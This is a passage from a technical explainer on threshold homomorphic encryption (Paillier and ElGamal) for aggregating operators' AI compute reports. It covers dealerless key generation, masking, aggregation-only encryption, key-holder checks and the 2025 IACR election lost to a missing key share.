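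This secrecy makes it awkward to calculate with shares. ElGamal exponents wrap around at q, which is public, so the shares can be random numbers below q that reveal nothing. Paillier exponents wrap around at N · φ(N), or 840 in the toy case. A trusted dealer who knows that number could hand out the shares 700, 500 and 96, which add up to 1,296, or 456 modulo 840. Key holders without a dealer can't know it, so their shares have to be plain integers that add up to d exactly. Such shares can reveal information about d. If they are all positive, the holder of 205 knows that d is at least 205. Real protocols avoid this by using random numbers, positive and negative, from a range far wider than d. This also complicates refreshing the shares later.

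Thresholds cause another difficulty, because Shamir's method can give the holders fractional weights. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 4 of a 3-of-5 arrangement want to decrypt. Their weights are 8/3, −2 and 1/3. With ElGamal they would divide by 3 modulo q, but here the modulus is a number that nobody may know. The usual solution is to multiply every weight by 5! = 120, which gives the whole numbers 320, −240 and 40. The result is 120 times the total, which anyone can divide by 120 modulo N because N is public.

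The factorial grows quickly with the number of key holders. In *Tiresias*, Friedman, Marmor and colleagues measured a shared key of 4,295 bits for 10 parties and 19,937 bits for 1,000. With five key holders, the effect is negligible.

### How a wrong partial decryption could slip through

Key holders must also prove that their partial decryptions are correct. The Chaum–Pedersen proof from the ElGamal systems can be run with the same steps in Paillier, but its security in ElGamal relies on q being prime. Modulo a product of two ordinary primes, some numbers other than 1 give 1 when raised to a small power, and a dishonest key holder could exploit them.

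If N = 209 = 11 · 19, the cube of 45 is 91,125, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. (Modulo N² there are also numbers whose cube is 1, but they are longer.) A dishonest key holder can multiply its correct partial decryption by such a number. The verifier's equation raises this extra factor to the power of the challenge, so the factor equals 1 whenever the challenge is a multiple of 3, and the false proof succeeds one time in three. The key holder computes the challenge itself, using a hash, so it can retry until a proof succeeds.

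The early protocols ruled this out by using safe primes, which are primes P for which (P − 1)/2 is also prime. The prime 19 is not safe, since (19 − 1)/2 = 9, and the 45 comes from the factor of 3 in that 9. If both primes are large and safe, the only numbers that return to 1 so quickly are a few that become 1 when squared, so the protocols work with squares.

### Keys from a trusted dealer

A dealer who makes the key alone can easily choose safe primes. *Sharing Decryption in the Context of Voting or Lotteries*, published by Fouque, Poupard and Stern in 2000, relied on such a dealer for the first threshold version of Paillier's scheme. Damgård and Jurik followed independently with a threshold version of a generalized Paillier scheme, whose ciphertexts can carry larger numbers, and also relied on a dealer.

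In *Multiparty Computation from Threshold Homomorphic Encryption*, Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen (2000) noted that a group needs to set up its threshold key only once, and that the work involved doesn't depend on how many computations come later. This suits compute reporting well. They also noted that a large group can supply encrypted inputs while a smaller one decrypts. In their scheme, either a trusted party or a general protocol for computing on secret inputs could do the one-time setup, but the general protocol would have been very slow for this purpose.

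Many designs still use a dealer. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes the simplest Paillier deployment as one in which a trusted dealer creates the key and a trusted decryptor holds all of it. It presents splitting the key among the plants as a more decentralized alternative.

A dealer would be hard to justify for compute reports. All the operators would have to trust it with all their figures, and if such a party existed, they could just send it the figures. A dealer could create the key in front of witnesses on a computer that they then destroy, but nobody could prove that no copy of P or Q had survived.

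### Doing without the dealer and the safe primes

In 2002, Joy Algesheimer, Jan Camenisch and Victor Shoup published a protocol for generating safe primes jointly, but Friedman and colleagues consider the task infeasible and note that nobody has implemented the protocol. Other researchers instead looked for proofs that would work with primes that meet weaker conditions.

In 2001, Damgård and Koprowski's *Practical Threshold RSA Signatures Without a Trusted Dealer* removed the need for both the dealer and safe primes. Their signature scheme was as fast as the best earlier one, and the method carries over to Paillier. However, it relies on new assumptions. One is, roughly, that nobody can find numbers like the 45 above. If that were false, a dishonest key holder could spoil a total without getting caught, though this alone wouldn't let it read any reports. Nobody has broken the assumptions,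 but few people have tried, which Friedman and colleagues consider a risk in itself.

Fouque and Stern, in *Fully Distributed Threshold RSA under Standard Assumptions*, instead accepted a slower scheme to avoid new assumptions. They used almost safe primes, meaning primes P for which (P − 1)/2 has no small factors. According to Friedman and colleagues, their proofs are about 30 times less efficient than Damgård and Koprowski's, and generating the primes would take about 1,000 times as long as generating ordinary ones.

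Baum and colleagues removed the proof altogether in 2016. In their method, the key holders first recover the random number r inside the ciphertext, then use it to recover the plaintext. But a key holder can sabotage the procedure without being identified, which operators and a regulator who already distrust each other would probably find intolerable.

Two key holders, such as a regulator and an auditor, can use a protocol by Carmit Hazay and colleagues to generate N, split d and decrypt, even if one of them cheats. Both must take part in every decryption, so two additive shares are enough and the protocol doesn't need Shamir's fractions. Burkhardt, Damgård and colleagues, in *Improved Distributed RSA Key Generation Using the Miller-Rabin Test*, call it the first fully secure two-party protocol with practical efficiency. It uses ordinary primes and standard assumptions, but each run of its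 proof misses a cheat half the time, so the parties have to repeat the proof 128 times for full security.

Generating N was slow at first. Hazay's team needed 15 minutes on average for a 2,048-bit N, even with a version that assumes both parties follow the rules. A 2018 protocol by Tore Frederiksen and colleagues is about ten times faster, though Burkhardt and colleagues note that it leaks a little information about the primes.

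### Making N together

Almost all protocols for generating N jointly follow a plan that Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published in 1997:

1. The key holders choose two random numbers, P and Q, in the form of additive shares. They discard candidates with small factors.
2. They multiply the two shared numbers with a protocol that reveals only the product, N.
3. They test whether N has exactly two prime factors, without revealing them. If the test fails, they start again.

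They usually have to start again many times. About one in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, so two random ones are both prime only about once in 126,000 tries. Discarding candidates with small factors greatly improves these odds. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Multiparty Generation of an RSA Modulus*, avoid such candidates from the start. Their parties choose a shared nonzero remainder for division by 3, another for division by 5, and so on through a list of small primes. They then use the Chinese remainder theorem to combine these remainders into one number that none of the small primes divides.

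The test in step 3 relies on φ(N) being N + 1 − P − Q, so anyone with shares of P and Q also has a share of φ(N). P and Q must both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The key holders take a random g from a publicly recognizable half of the numbers below N and check whether g^(φ(N)/4) is 1 or −1 modulo N, as it always is when P and Q are prime.

Suppose three key holders share P as 11 + 4 + 4 and Q as 3 + 4 + 4, so that N = 209, and they draw g = 2. The first holder raises g to the power (210 − 11 − 3)/4 = 49 modulo 209 and publishes the result, 193. The other two each raise g to the power (4 + 4)/4 = 2 and publish 4. The product of the other two holders' values is 16, and 193 is −16 modulo 209, so the candidate N passes.

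Suppose instead that the shares of P are 7, 4 and 4, and the shares of Q are 15, 4 and 4, so P = 15, Q = 23 and N = 345. With the same g, the holders publish 62, 4 and 4. Since 4 · 4 = 16 and 62 is neither 16 nor −16 modulo 345, they reject the candidate.

A bad N can pass by luck, so the holders repeat the test with new values of g. Chuang, Hsu and Lee proved in *Advancements in Distributed RSA Key Generation* that a bad N has at most a one in four chance of passing each test, apart from one trivial exception. For 25 years, cryptographers had assumed the chance could be as high as one in two. The new bound halves the number of repetitions needed for an error chance of about 1 in 10²⁰, from 67 to 34.

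The original protocol assumed that most parties are honest and that all of them follow the rules. Chen, Cohen and colleagues protect against any number of cheats, as long as one party is honest. To keep this practical, they use the more demanding check that preserves secrecy only when a candidate N passes the test. If N fails, the parties reveal all their secret inputs for that attempt and check each other's work openly, which is safe because they then discard those numbers.

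Chen, Hazay and colleagues (2021) report the largest tests in *Diogenes*, running their protocol with up to 4,000 parties. Generating a 2,048-bit N among 1,000 parties took less than 6 minutes when everyone was assumed to follow the rules, and less than 25 minutes with protection against cheating. A coordinator does much of the work but handles only public data. If the protocol stops early, it identifies a party that cheated, which would help a regulator decide whom to exclude.

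Burkhardt and colleagues report that the speed optimizations in Diogenes made attacks possible in real systems, and that other researchers have demonstrated such attacks. Their own protocol uses a more discriminating primality test, which was 3 to 14 times faster than Boneh and Franklin's when most parties were honest, but slower otherwise. A 3-of-5 arrangement already assumes that at most two key holders are dishonest, so it could benefit from this speedup. However, Burkhardt and colleagues have measured protection against active cheating only for three parties.

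### What Tiresias changed

By 2021, a large group could generate an N from ordinary primes, but had to choose between fast proofs that relied on doubtful assumptions and slow proofs that relied on standard ones. Friedman and colleagues removed the need to choose. Their protocol uses essentially the same fast proof as Damgård and Koprowski's, but they add a new argument that cheating on it is as hard as factoring N.

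In the earlier example, someone who knows that 45³ is 1 modulo 209 can subtract 1 from 45 and compute the greatest common divisor of 44 and 209. The result is 11, one of the secret primes. Numbers that would let a key holder cheat exist, but finding one amounts to factoring N, which would break the whole scheme anyway.

For this to work, P − 1 and Q − 1 must share no factor other than 2. If 3 divided both, a number could return to 1 after three steps without revealing either prime. The key holders can check the condition without knowing the primes, because the greatest common divisor of P − 1 and Q − 1 equals that of N − 1 and Q − 1, and N − 1 is public. About one candidate in five fails, so key generation takes about 1.2 times as long.

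Each key holder's proof compares its partial decryption with a public value, g raised to the power of its share. With ordinary primes, the powers of a random g may also miss part of the available range, so a cheat might use an exponent that matches the public value but gives a different partial decryption. Friedman and colleagues prove that g almost certainly misses only a part linked to small factors, and that exploiting this gap would again give the cheat a way to factor N.

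The full protocol runs as follows:

1. The key holders generate N with Diogenes, plus the additional checks.
2. They compute integer shares of d from their shares of φ(N).
3. Each publishes g raised to the power of its share and proves that it knows the share, much as Belenios trustees do.
4. To decrypt, each raises the ciphertext to the power of its share, up to a fixed public factor, and attaches the proof.
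5. Anyone checks the proofs, combines the partial decryptions and divides out the known factors.

It remains secure even if all but one of the key holders are corrupt, provided the threshold is high enough and the attacker chooses whom to corrupt in advance.

Most of the computation in such proofs is exponentiation with exponents thousands of bits long. Friedman and colleagues count 2 of these exponentiations per proof for their own method, 64 for Fouque and Stern's, and 128 for Hazay's. A key holder can also cover many ciphertexts with one proof. Using batches of 1,000 ciphertexts on a 96-processor cloud server, Friedman and colleagues achieved about 50 decryptions per second with 100 parties and 3.6 with 1,000 parties.

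A 2,048-bit N is normally considered to give 112 bits of security, meaning that an attack takes about 2¹¹² steps, but the security argument guarantees only about 100 bits for the proofs. A 3,072-bit N raises the guarantee to 115 bits, so a new system would probably use the larger size.

### One decryption every three months

A quarterly total requires one decryption. In Friedman and colleagues' tests with ten parties, each key holder took 0.15 seconds to produce a partial decryption with its proof, and checking and combining them took another 0.09 seconds. The slowest of the older proofs, with 64 times as many large exponentiations, would probably bring the whole procedure to around ten seconds, which would make no practical difference to a regulator. For this use, the main benefit of Tiresias is that it works with an N that key holders can realistically generate together, under an assumption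 that Paillier encryption already needs.

Speed would matter if the scheme also produced a total for each customer, to catch customers who split a training run among several providers. Tiresias would need about 14 seconds to decrypt 1,000 such totals with ten key holders.

For a single total, the main concern is how long key generation takes. Friedman and colleagues did not time it, and the Diogenes figures cover only generating N, not the shares of d or their accompanying public values. Veugen, Attema and Spini (2019), in *An implementation of the Paillier crypto system with threshold decryption*, implemented key generation without a dealer, but they ran it on a single computer and assumed that the parties follow the protocol.

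Spending a whole day on key generation would be acceptable for a key that lasts for years. The greater difficulty is the amount of specialized software that has to be correct. The simplest ElGamal key generation needs a dozen lines of code, while a joint Paillier key requires a sieve, secure multiplication, a primality test on hidden numbers, a way to compute d from shares, and several kinds of proof. Given the attacks on fast implementations, the operators should insist that independent experts review all of it.

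### Choosing between Paillier and ElGamal

The two schemes differ most in key generation. In *Adaptive Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Cryptosystems* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2026), 16 computers on different continents took 0.31 seconds to jointly create the type of key that ElGamal needs.

| | Exponential ElGamal | Paillier |
|---|---|---|
| Joint setup | Random numbers and simple proofs; 0.31 seconds for 16 parties | Repeated search for a suitable N; under 25 minutes for 1,000 parties, for N alone |
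| Finding the total | Search of about √N steps each way for a total below N | One subtraction and one division |
| Suitable units | Chip-hours, or blocks of about 10²⁰ operations | Any, including single operations |
| Size of a ciphertext | 8,192 bits in ElectionGuard; roughly 500 bits on an elliptic curve | 4,096 bits for a 2,048-bit N; 6,144 bits for a 3,072-bit N |

With five reports per quarter, ciphertext size hardly matters, and the units hardly matter either if the regulator wants only total chip-hours. ElGamal is the better choice for that task because its setup is much simpler. Paillier becomes attractive if each report contains many figures, or if the figures vary too widely for one coarse unit.

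Encryption based on class groups, which are algebraic structures from number theory, may eventually combine the advantages of both. Anyone can construct a group from public random numbers, so no one has to generate secret primes, and decryption still gives the total without a search. Lennart Braun, Damgård and Claudio Orlandi built a threshold version in *Secure Multiparty Computation from Threshold Encryption based on Class Groups* (2022), and Friedman and colleagues borrowed its method for keeping integer shares small. The slides for a talk on *Tiresias* nevertheless give reasons to prefer Paillier: it is simpler, its security assumption is better established, and software written for cryptographic use already exists.

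## Plant, sensor and device data: making sure only the total is opened

With either scheme, a quorum can open a single report as easily as the total. Engineers who add up data from factories, sensors and phones face the same problem. Some trust the key holders to decrypt only the total, while others have changed the encryption so that a single report can't be decrypted by itself.

### Masks instead of a key

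*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* deals with industrial gas plants that belong to different companies. The plants could save money by moving production to wherever electricity is cheapest that day. To arrange this, a coordinator needs their combined planned shipments, but a single plant's figures could reveal its production schedule, outages and spare capacity.

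With ordinary Paillier encryption, the single decryptor could collude with the coordinator to read every plant's figures. If the plants split the key among themselves and decryption requires every share, nobody can decrypt a plant's figures without that plant's help.

The paper uses masking rather than either of the other two options because masking requires the fewest messages. Coordination takes many rounds (30 on one simulated day), and each round needs new sums.

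| Method | Messages per sum, for P participants | Three plants | Five operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | P | 3 | 5 |
| Paillier with one decryptor | P + 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Threshold Paillier with a quorum of k | P + 2k | 9 (3-of-3) | 11 (3-of-5) |
| Secret sharing through the coordinator | 2P(P − 1) + P | 15 | 45 |

The difference between 5 and 11 messages does not matter for a quarterly compute total. More interestingly, masking has no key holders. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose operators A, B and C have the figures 2,200, 1,800 and 1,500. A and B share the number 731, A and C share 5,204, and B and C share 3,318.

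- A sends 2,200 + 731 + 5,204 = 8,135.
- B sends 1,800 − 731 + 3,318 = 4,387.
- C sends 1,500 − 5,204 − 3,318 = −7,022.

The three messages add up to 5,500, the correct total. Real systems work modulo a large number so that a masked figure looks random. To unmask A's figure, the coordinator would need the help of both B and C. Together, B and C could find it anyway by subtracting their own figures from the total, and no method that reveals the exact total can prevent that.

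The participants need new masks for every sum. If A reused its masks next quarter and sent 8,435, the coordinator would know that A's figure had grown by 300. In practice, each pair agrees on one secret seed and computes new masks from it for each round.

Masking works only if everyone takes part, which is a serious drawback for compute reporting. If C sends nothing, the other two messages add up to 12,522, which is meaningless. Any operator could therefore block the total by staying silent, or ruin it by sending a random number. The plants in the paper are assumed to follow the protocol, but operators who dislike a regulation might not.

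The masks also protect only the shipment figures. Each plant starts by sending the coordinator its usual shipments and costs unmasked, and later sends its cost under each candidate schedule. Similarly, operators would gain little from encrypting a chip-hour figure that the regulator could work out from another filing.

The paper reports no timings for the cryptography, but it does measure the benefit of coordination, which cut the plants' combined production and shipping costs by 19.77% in a 31-day simulation. It also simulates an attack in which everyone else colludes against one plant. With about a month of that plant's unmasked data and some background knowledge, the attackers could accurately reconstruct its private cost parameters. Data from additional days helped them much more than additional data from the same day. A long series of an operator's compute figures might similarly reveal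 more about the operator than its size.

### A quorum with nothing to stop it

Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *A Threshold Homomorphic Blockchain Architecture for Secure and Scalable IoT Sensor Data*, split a Paillier key. Their sensors encrypt and sign each reading and send it to a group of validators, the computers that jointly maintain a blockchain. One validator multiplies the ciphertexts and proposes a block containing the encrypted readings and the encrypted total. The others vote on the block, and a quorum of validators then decrypts the total.

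The blockchain serves as the public log, so every validator can see which aggregate the group agreed on. But the protocol has no rule that validators may decrypt only that aggregate, and relies instead on quorum size and fines. In Dewangan and Msahli's model, a validator earns more by being honest than by cheating if the fine is larger than the gain from cheating minus the reward for honest work.

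That model assumes that cheating validators are always caught and fined, but validators who decrypt a single reading in private leave no trace. If a cheating validator is caught with probability q and otherwise keeps the reward, the fine must exceed the gain from cheating divided by q, minus the reward. No fine is large enough if q is zero. For a gain of 100 and a reward of 10, the fine must exceed 90 if detection is certain and 9,990 if its probability is 1%.

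The way the validators form the total has another weakness. Each reading comes with a weight, because the system computes weighted sums. According to the text, the sensor's signature covers this weight, but in the formulas it covers only the sensor's identity, the ciphertext and a one-time number. A dishonest validator could then change the weights without invalidating any signature. Setting all but one to zero would make the "total" a single reading.

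It could even extract every reading at once. Suppose the five operators' reports of 2,200, 1,800, 1,500, 900 and 600 had the weights 1, 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹² and 10¹⁶. The weighted total would be 6,000,900,150,018,002,200, which is the five reports written next to each other in reverse order: 600, 0900, 1500, 1800, 2200. A key holder that opened only this "aggregate" would reveal all five reports. The other validators could prevent this by checking the weights before they vote, but they would need to know what the weights should be.

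Encryption and threshold decryption are fast enough to be practical. With 16 validators and a 2,048-bit key, encryption took 7.2 milliseconds and threshold decryption 13.8 milliseconds on an emulated network. *A Computational Review of Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms for the Smart Grid* (Ramirez and Sebastian-Cardenas, 2024), a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives figures for larger keys. These come from a 2023 survey that ran ordinary Paillier, with an undivided key, on a desktop processor.

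| Key length | Key generation | Encryption | Addition | Decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 bits | 0.18 s | 20 ms | 0.23 ms | 26 ms |
| 4,096 bits | 4.3 s | 43 ms | 0.21 ms | 56 ms |

The laboratory is interested in electricity meters, whose readings can show when people are at home. Computation time adds up over millions of meters, but summing five compute reports would take about a millisecond.

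### Ciphertexts that open only as a sum

App developers want statistics from millions of devices without seeing what any one user does. *Heli*, by Lehmkuhl, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, divides the work of computing them between two servers. The developer would run the aggregator, which collects and combines the ciphertexts. The decryptor, which might belong to a non-profit, opens the total.

Ordinary homomorphic encryption does not ensure that only the total is decrypted. A dishonest aggregator could send the decryptor one user's ciphertext and claim that it was the total, or mix in ciphertexts from an earlier round. The decryptor sees only a single ciphertext and can't tell the difference.

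Their solution, aggregation-only encryption, resembles masking, but the decryptor knows the masks:

1. The decryptor gives each participant a secret key, once, and remembers the sum of all the keys.
2. In each round, everyone hashes the round's name to get the same public number. A participant raises this number to the power of its key to get its mask, and multiplies the mask by g^m, where m is its figure.
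3. The aggregator multiplies the ciphertexts together, which also multiplies the masks.
4. The decryptor raises the public number to the sum of the keys, divides the result out and searches for the total, as in exponential ElGamal.

The toy numbers from ElGamal work here too, with p = 23, g = 2 and exponents that wrap around at 11. Suppose the round's name hashes to 3.

| | Figure | Key | Mask | Ciphertext |
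|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 2 | 5 | 3⁵ = 13 | 13 · 2² = 6 |
| Operator B | 3 | 7 | 3⁷ = 2 | 2 · 2³ = 16 |
| Operator C | 4 | 3 | 3³ = 4 | 4 · 2⁴ = 18 |
| Combined | 9 | 4 | 12 | 3 |

Working modulo 23, the decryptor calculates 3⁴ = 12 and divides 3 by 12 to get 6, which is 2⁹, so the total is 9. If the aggregator sends only A's ciphertext, 6, the decryptor divides it by 12 and gets 12, which is 2¹⁰. The answer is then 10, although A's figure is 2. With numbers of realistic size, the result would almost certainly be far outside the range of possible totals, so the search would fail and the decryptor would know something was wrong.

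At any given time, some devices are offline, so the aggregator also sends a list of missing participants, and the decryptor leaves out their keys. But if the aggregator claimed that everyone except A was missing, the decryptor would open A's figure, so the servers agree beforehand on which sets of participants are acceptable. If they tolerate one absence, a dishonest aggregator can leave out any one participant undetected. The decryptor also moves on to the next round after each attempt, even a failed one, so the aggregator can't try several lists on the same data.

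Users' privacy is safe as long as one of the two servers is honest. The protection increases participants' work by at most 5% compared with a plain ElGamal version. In a test with ten million simulated devices, each reporting 32 yes-or-no values, one round cost the aggregator $1.13 in cloud computing and the decryptor 0.000025 cents.

For compute reports, this would remove most of the need to trust the second server to check what it decrypts. But the decryptor knows every operator's key, so it could read any report it obtained. Operators would have to send their reports privately to the aggregator instead of posting them on a public log, so operators and outsiders could no longer add up the reports themselves. Lehmkuhl and colleagues' system also doesn't guarantee a correct total if a server cheats. They leave open how best to extend it to more than two servers, so it can't yet replace a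 3-of-5 arrangement.

Google uses a related system on phones. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how it will measure the accuracy of Android's SafetyCore service, which helps apps detect unwanted content. Google's earlier protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages. In the new one, each phone sends a single message, encrypted with a lattice-based method, and combining the messages also combines their keys. Small, changing committees of phones hold hints that together unlock only the total, with random noise added.

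The server's part runs inside protected hardware, which proves to the phones that it is running the published code. An attacker would have to defeat both the hardware and the cryptography to see an individual's data. Gascón and Raykova give no running times or costs.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues describe an attack that works despite the committee in Willow, another protocol in which each device sends a single message. A dishonest server discards all but one of the real submissions and adds fake ones until there are enough to permit decryption. It knows the fake values, so it can subtract them from the total to get the real one. Proof that the server runs the right code makes this harder, but it doesn't show that every phone is real. A fake reporter would be easy to spot among five well-known companies, but somebody would have to check.

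### What each key holder must check

Plain threshold encryption keeps the public log and works with any number of key holders, but they must themselves enforce the rule that only the total is decrypted. If they decrypt whatever anyone sends them, one dishonest official can get a single report opened, even if all five key holders are honest.

Benaloh and colleagues consider this a realistic danger in elections. Trustees rarely have the tools or expertise to examine what they decrypt, and they usually run software from a single supplier. Even if that software is correct, the researchers doubt that anyone would notice an authority asking for a few extra decryptions.

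For compute reports, each key holder could follow this procedure:

1. Before the quarter's deadline, get the agreed list of reporters. After the deadline, download the log and compare its hash with the other key holders', to make sure that everyone has the same version.
2. Check that there is exactly one report from each operator on the list and none from anyone else. Verify the signatures, the reporting period and the proofs that the figures are within the permitted range.
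3. Multiply the reports together. Refuse to continue unless the result is identical to the ciphertext that the regulator wants opened.
4. Check that nobody has already opened a total for this quarter, and refuse every other request.
5. Compute the partial decryption and publish it with a proof of correctness, the aggregate ciphertext and the hash of the log.

Checking that the ciphertext is not one of the reports can't replace the third step, because anyone can disguise a report by multiplying it by an encryption of zero. In the earlier ElGamal example, operator A's report was (2, 3). Multiplying it by (4, 2), an encryption of zero, gives (8, 6), which isn't on the log but still decrypts to A's figure of 2. Recalculating the aggregate catches both this and altered weights.

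The second step requires proofs tied to the operator's name. Otherwise, an accomplice could copy A's ciphertext, disguise it and submit it as its own report, and the total would include A's figure twice.

A computer can do all of this for five reports in a fraction of a second. The checking program is much simpler than the software that generates a shared Paillier key, so key holders could reasonably commission their own versions. If they all use one program from the regulator, a single hidden change to it could disable every check.

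The published proofs let operators confirm that the key holders opened the right ciphertext, but not that they opened nothing else.

### When two totals reveal one report

Key holders who open only correct totals can still reveal a single report if they open two totals that differ only by that report. Suppose the fourth operator, which used 0.9 billion chip-hours, misses the deadline. The key holders open a total of 6.1 billion for the other four. A week later the missing report arrives, and they open a new total of 7.0 billion. Anyone can then subtract the first total from the second to get the fourth operator's figure.

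Corrections cause a similar problem. If the first operator finds that it used 1.2 billion chip-hours, not 2.2 billion, a revised total of 6.0 billion reveals the size of its mistake, and the log shows who sent the correction.

So a late or corrected report must not lead to a second opening. The simplest solution is for the operator to include the difference in its next report. The first operator would subtract 1.0 billion from its next figure, and the fourth would add 0.9 billion. Each quarterly total would be slightly wrong, but the errors would cancel out over time. The range proofs would need to allow for unusually high figures, and possibly negative ones.

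The key holders also need a rule for reports missing at the deadline. They can wait, which lets any operator delay the total, or they can open the total without the missing report and never open another total for that quarter. The second option seems better, because the regulator can identify the late operator from the log and fine it.

Opening several totals can reveal a single operator's figure, even if any two of the totals differ by at least two operators. Suppose the key holders open totals for the first and second operators (4.0 billion), the first and third (3.7 billion), and the second and third (3.3 billion). Adding the first two totals, subtracting the third and halving the result gives the first operator's figure, 2.2 billion.

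A regulator might reasonably want subtotals, for example by country or type of chip. It should settle the full list of totals before anyone reports, so that operators can check that no combination of totals reveals a single company's figure. Even one total per quarter reveals something about an operator that joins or leaves, although normal growth at the other companies makes its figure harder to estimate.

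Large systems can hide these differences with noise. In an extension of *Heli*, both servers add a random number to the total, so that the result hardly depends on any one participant. This technique, called differential privacy, works well with ten million phones but badly with five operators. Hiding a contribution of 2.2 billion chip-hours at a common setting (a privacy parameter of 1) would require an average error of about 2.2 billion on a total of 7.0 billion.

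### Decryption logs from secure hardware

Benaloh and colleagues propose exposing secret decryptions by putting the shares in hardware that records every use. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which program it is running and what the program did. The signature can be traced to the manufacturer.

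In their design, several enclaves on different machines run the same open-source program and generate a threshold key together. Each attests that it has deleted every secret except its own share. An election administrator then sends them ciphertexts, which they decrypt and log. At the end, the enclaves erase their shares and publish a final attestation that lists everything they decrypted, including any extra ballots.

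This would give operators evidence that nobody opened their reports, which no proof of correct decryption can provide. But the enclaves decrypt whatever the administrator sends, because they have no access to the ballots and can't check whether a request is legitimate. A later audit would reveal that a report had been opened, but wouldn't make it secret again. An election is audited within weeks, but a compute key might last for years, so the enclaves would have to publish their logs every quarter or use a new key each time.

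With so few reports, the program could also do some of the checking itself. It could contain the five operators' public signature keys and decrypt only the product of five reports signed for the current quarter. That would block most improper requests instead of just recording them.

An administrator could still falsely declare that an enclave has failed, and so avoid accounting for its share. The other enclaves must then replace their shares so that the missing one becomes useless. An enclave also loses its memory when the power goes off. If it saves its state to disk, an attacker can restore an old copy, use the share and then restore the copy again, so that the log never shows the decryption. The same attack would defeat a limit of one opening per quarter. Hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices for storing keys, avoid the power problem but are expensive and harder to operate.

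Enclaves also have a long history of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing or memory use. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find more of them, which is why Google doesn't rely on the hardware alone. In the election design, an attacker who extracts a quorum of shares can decrypt everything on another machine without leaving a trace in the enclaves' logs. Using machines from different manufacturers makes this harder, since the attacker would probably need to find a separate weakness in each manufacturer's hardware.

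## The 2025 IACR election: a total lost with one key share

The safeguards described so far stop key holders from decrypting too much. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the leading academic conferences in cryptography, had the opposite problem when its key holders could not decrypt the result of a month-long member vote.

### What happened

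IACR has used Helios for its yearly elections since 2010, as Keeler and Smyth note. The 2025 vote ran from 17 October to 16 November and was meant to elect four officers and three directors. According to the minutes of a board meeting on 9 October (IACR, 2025), preparations were going as planned.

Each of the three election committee members held one share of the decryption key, and Helios needed all three. Two members completed their part of the decryption after the vote closed, but the third, Moti Yung of Google, had lost his share. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the association's statement, which called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that obtaining the result was technically impossible.

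The earlier ElGamal example shows why two partial decryptions don't reveal the total. The aggregate ciphertext was (12, 8), and the three partial decryptions were 3, 18 and 4. If the 4 is missing, dividing 8 by 3 · 18 modulo 23 gives 1, which is g^total multiplied by the missing number. That number could be any of 11 values, each giving a different total between 0 and 10. Calculating the lost key share from its public value would require solving the discrete logarithm problem. If IACR's members could do that at full size, they could also read each other's ballots.

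The association voided the election and started a new one on Friday 21 November. heise online's *WTF* reports that Yung resigned as a key holder, that any two of the three shares would now be enough to decrypt the result, and that all key holders would have to follow a fixed procedure for handling their shares. The rerun evidently produced a result, since IACR lists Allison Bishop, until then its vice-president, as president for 2026 to 2028.

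Ben Adida, who created Helios, told the New York Times that managing secret keys is the hardest part of such a system, even for the world's best cryptographers (Newser, *Cryptographers' Secret Vote Has One Bizarre Problem*).

### Why the association had wanted all three

According to IACR's statement, the reason was that no two key holders should be able to collude to determine the outcome or the contents of individual votes. "Determine" presumably means "find out" here, because the proofs in Helios rule out a faked tally but don't stop colluding key holders from counting the votes early or decrypting a single ballot.

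In *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Security Cryptography Whatever*, the hosts and their guest believed that the standard version of Helios has no setting for a lower threshold, though other programmers have written versions that do. Key holders can get the same effect without new software if each gives a copy of their share to a neighbor.

Because Helios publishes every encrypted ballot, the new rule lets any two of the three key holders open any ballot, which the association had wanted to prevent. Readers of Schneier's blog quickly noticed this. One suggested a 3-of-5 arrangement, which would have kept the old protection against two colluders and also survived the loss of two shares. It would need two more trustworthy people and a more complicated way of generating the key.

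### How often a key would fail

Suppose that each key holder loses its share with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. A 3-of-3 arrangement works only if all three keep theirs, which has a probability of 0.99³, or 97.03%. It therefore fails 2.97% of the time, almost three times as often as a single key held by one person. A 2-of-3 arrangement fails only if at least two holders lose their shares:

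3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

The same method gives the risk to secrecy. Suppose each share also has a 1% chance of reaching someone who wants to read individual reports, through theft or the key holder's cooperation.

| Arrangement | Nobody can open the total | Someone can read individual reports |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 1% | 1% |
| 2-of-2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
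| 3-of-3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 5-of-5 | 4.90% | 0.00000001% |

IACR's move from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 made a lost result about 100 times less likely and a breach of secrecy about 300 times more likely. On these assumptions, both are less likely with 3-of-5 than with 2-of-3.

The 1% is a guess, but a plausible one. IACR held 16 yearly elections with Helios from 2010 to 2025. If all of them had three key holders and required every share, a 1% loss rate would give a 38% chance of at least one failure.

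An election key also has to last only a few months. If a compute-reporting scheme used one key for five years, each holder had a 1% chance per year of losing its share, and lost shares were not replaced, a 3-of-3 arrangement would have a 14% chance of failing and a 2-of-3 arrangement a 0.7% chance.

### Losses that come together

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that key shares are lost independently. Key holders typically run identical software, as Benaloh and colleagues point out, so one bug could corrupt every share. The holders may also have followed the same bad instructions or stored their devices in the same safe.

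Even a small risk of losing all the shares at once outweighs the risk of losing them separately. If there is a 0.5% chance that a single fault destroys all the shares, the failure rate of a 2-of-3 arrangement rises from 0.03% to 0.53%. Moving to 3-of-5 lowers it only to 0.50%. Having the key holders use different software and storage would then be more useful than adding more of them.

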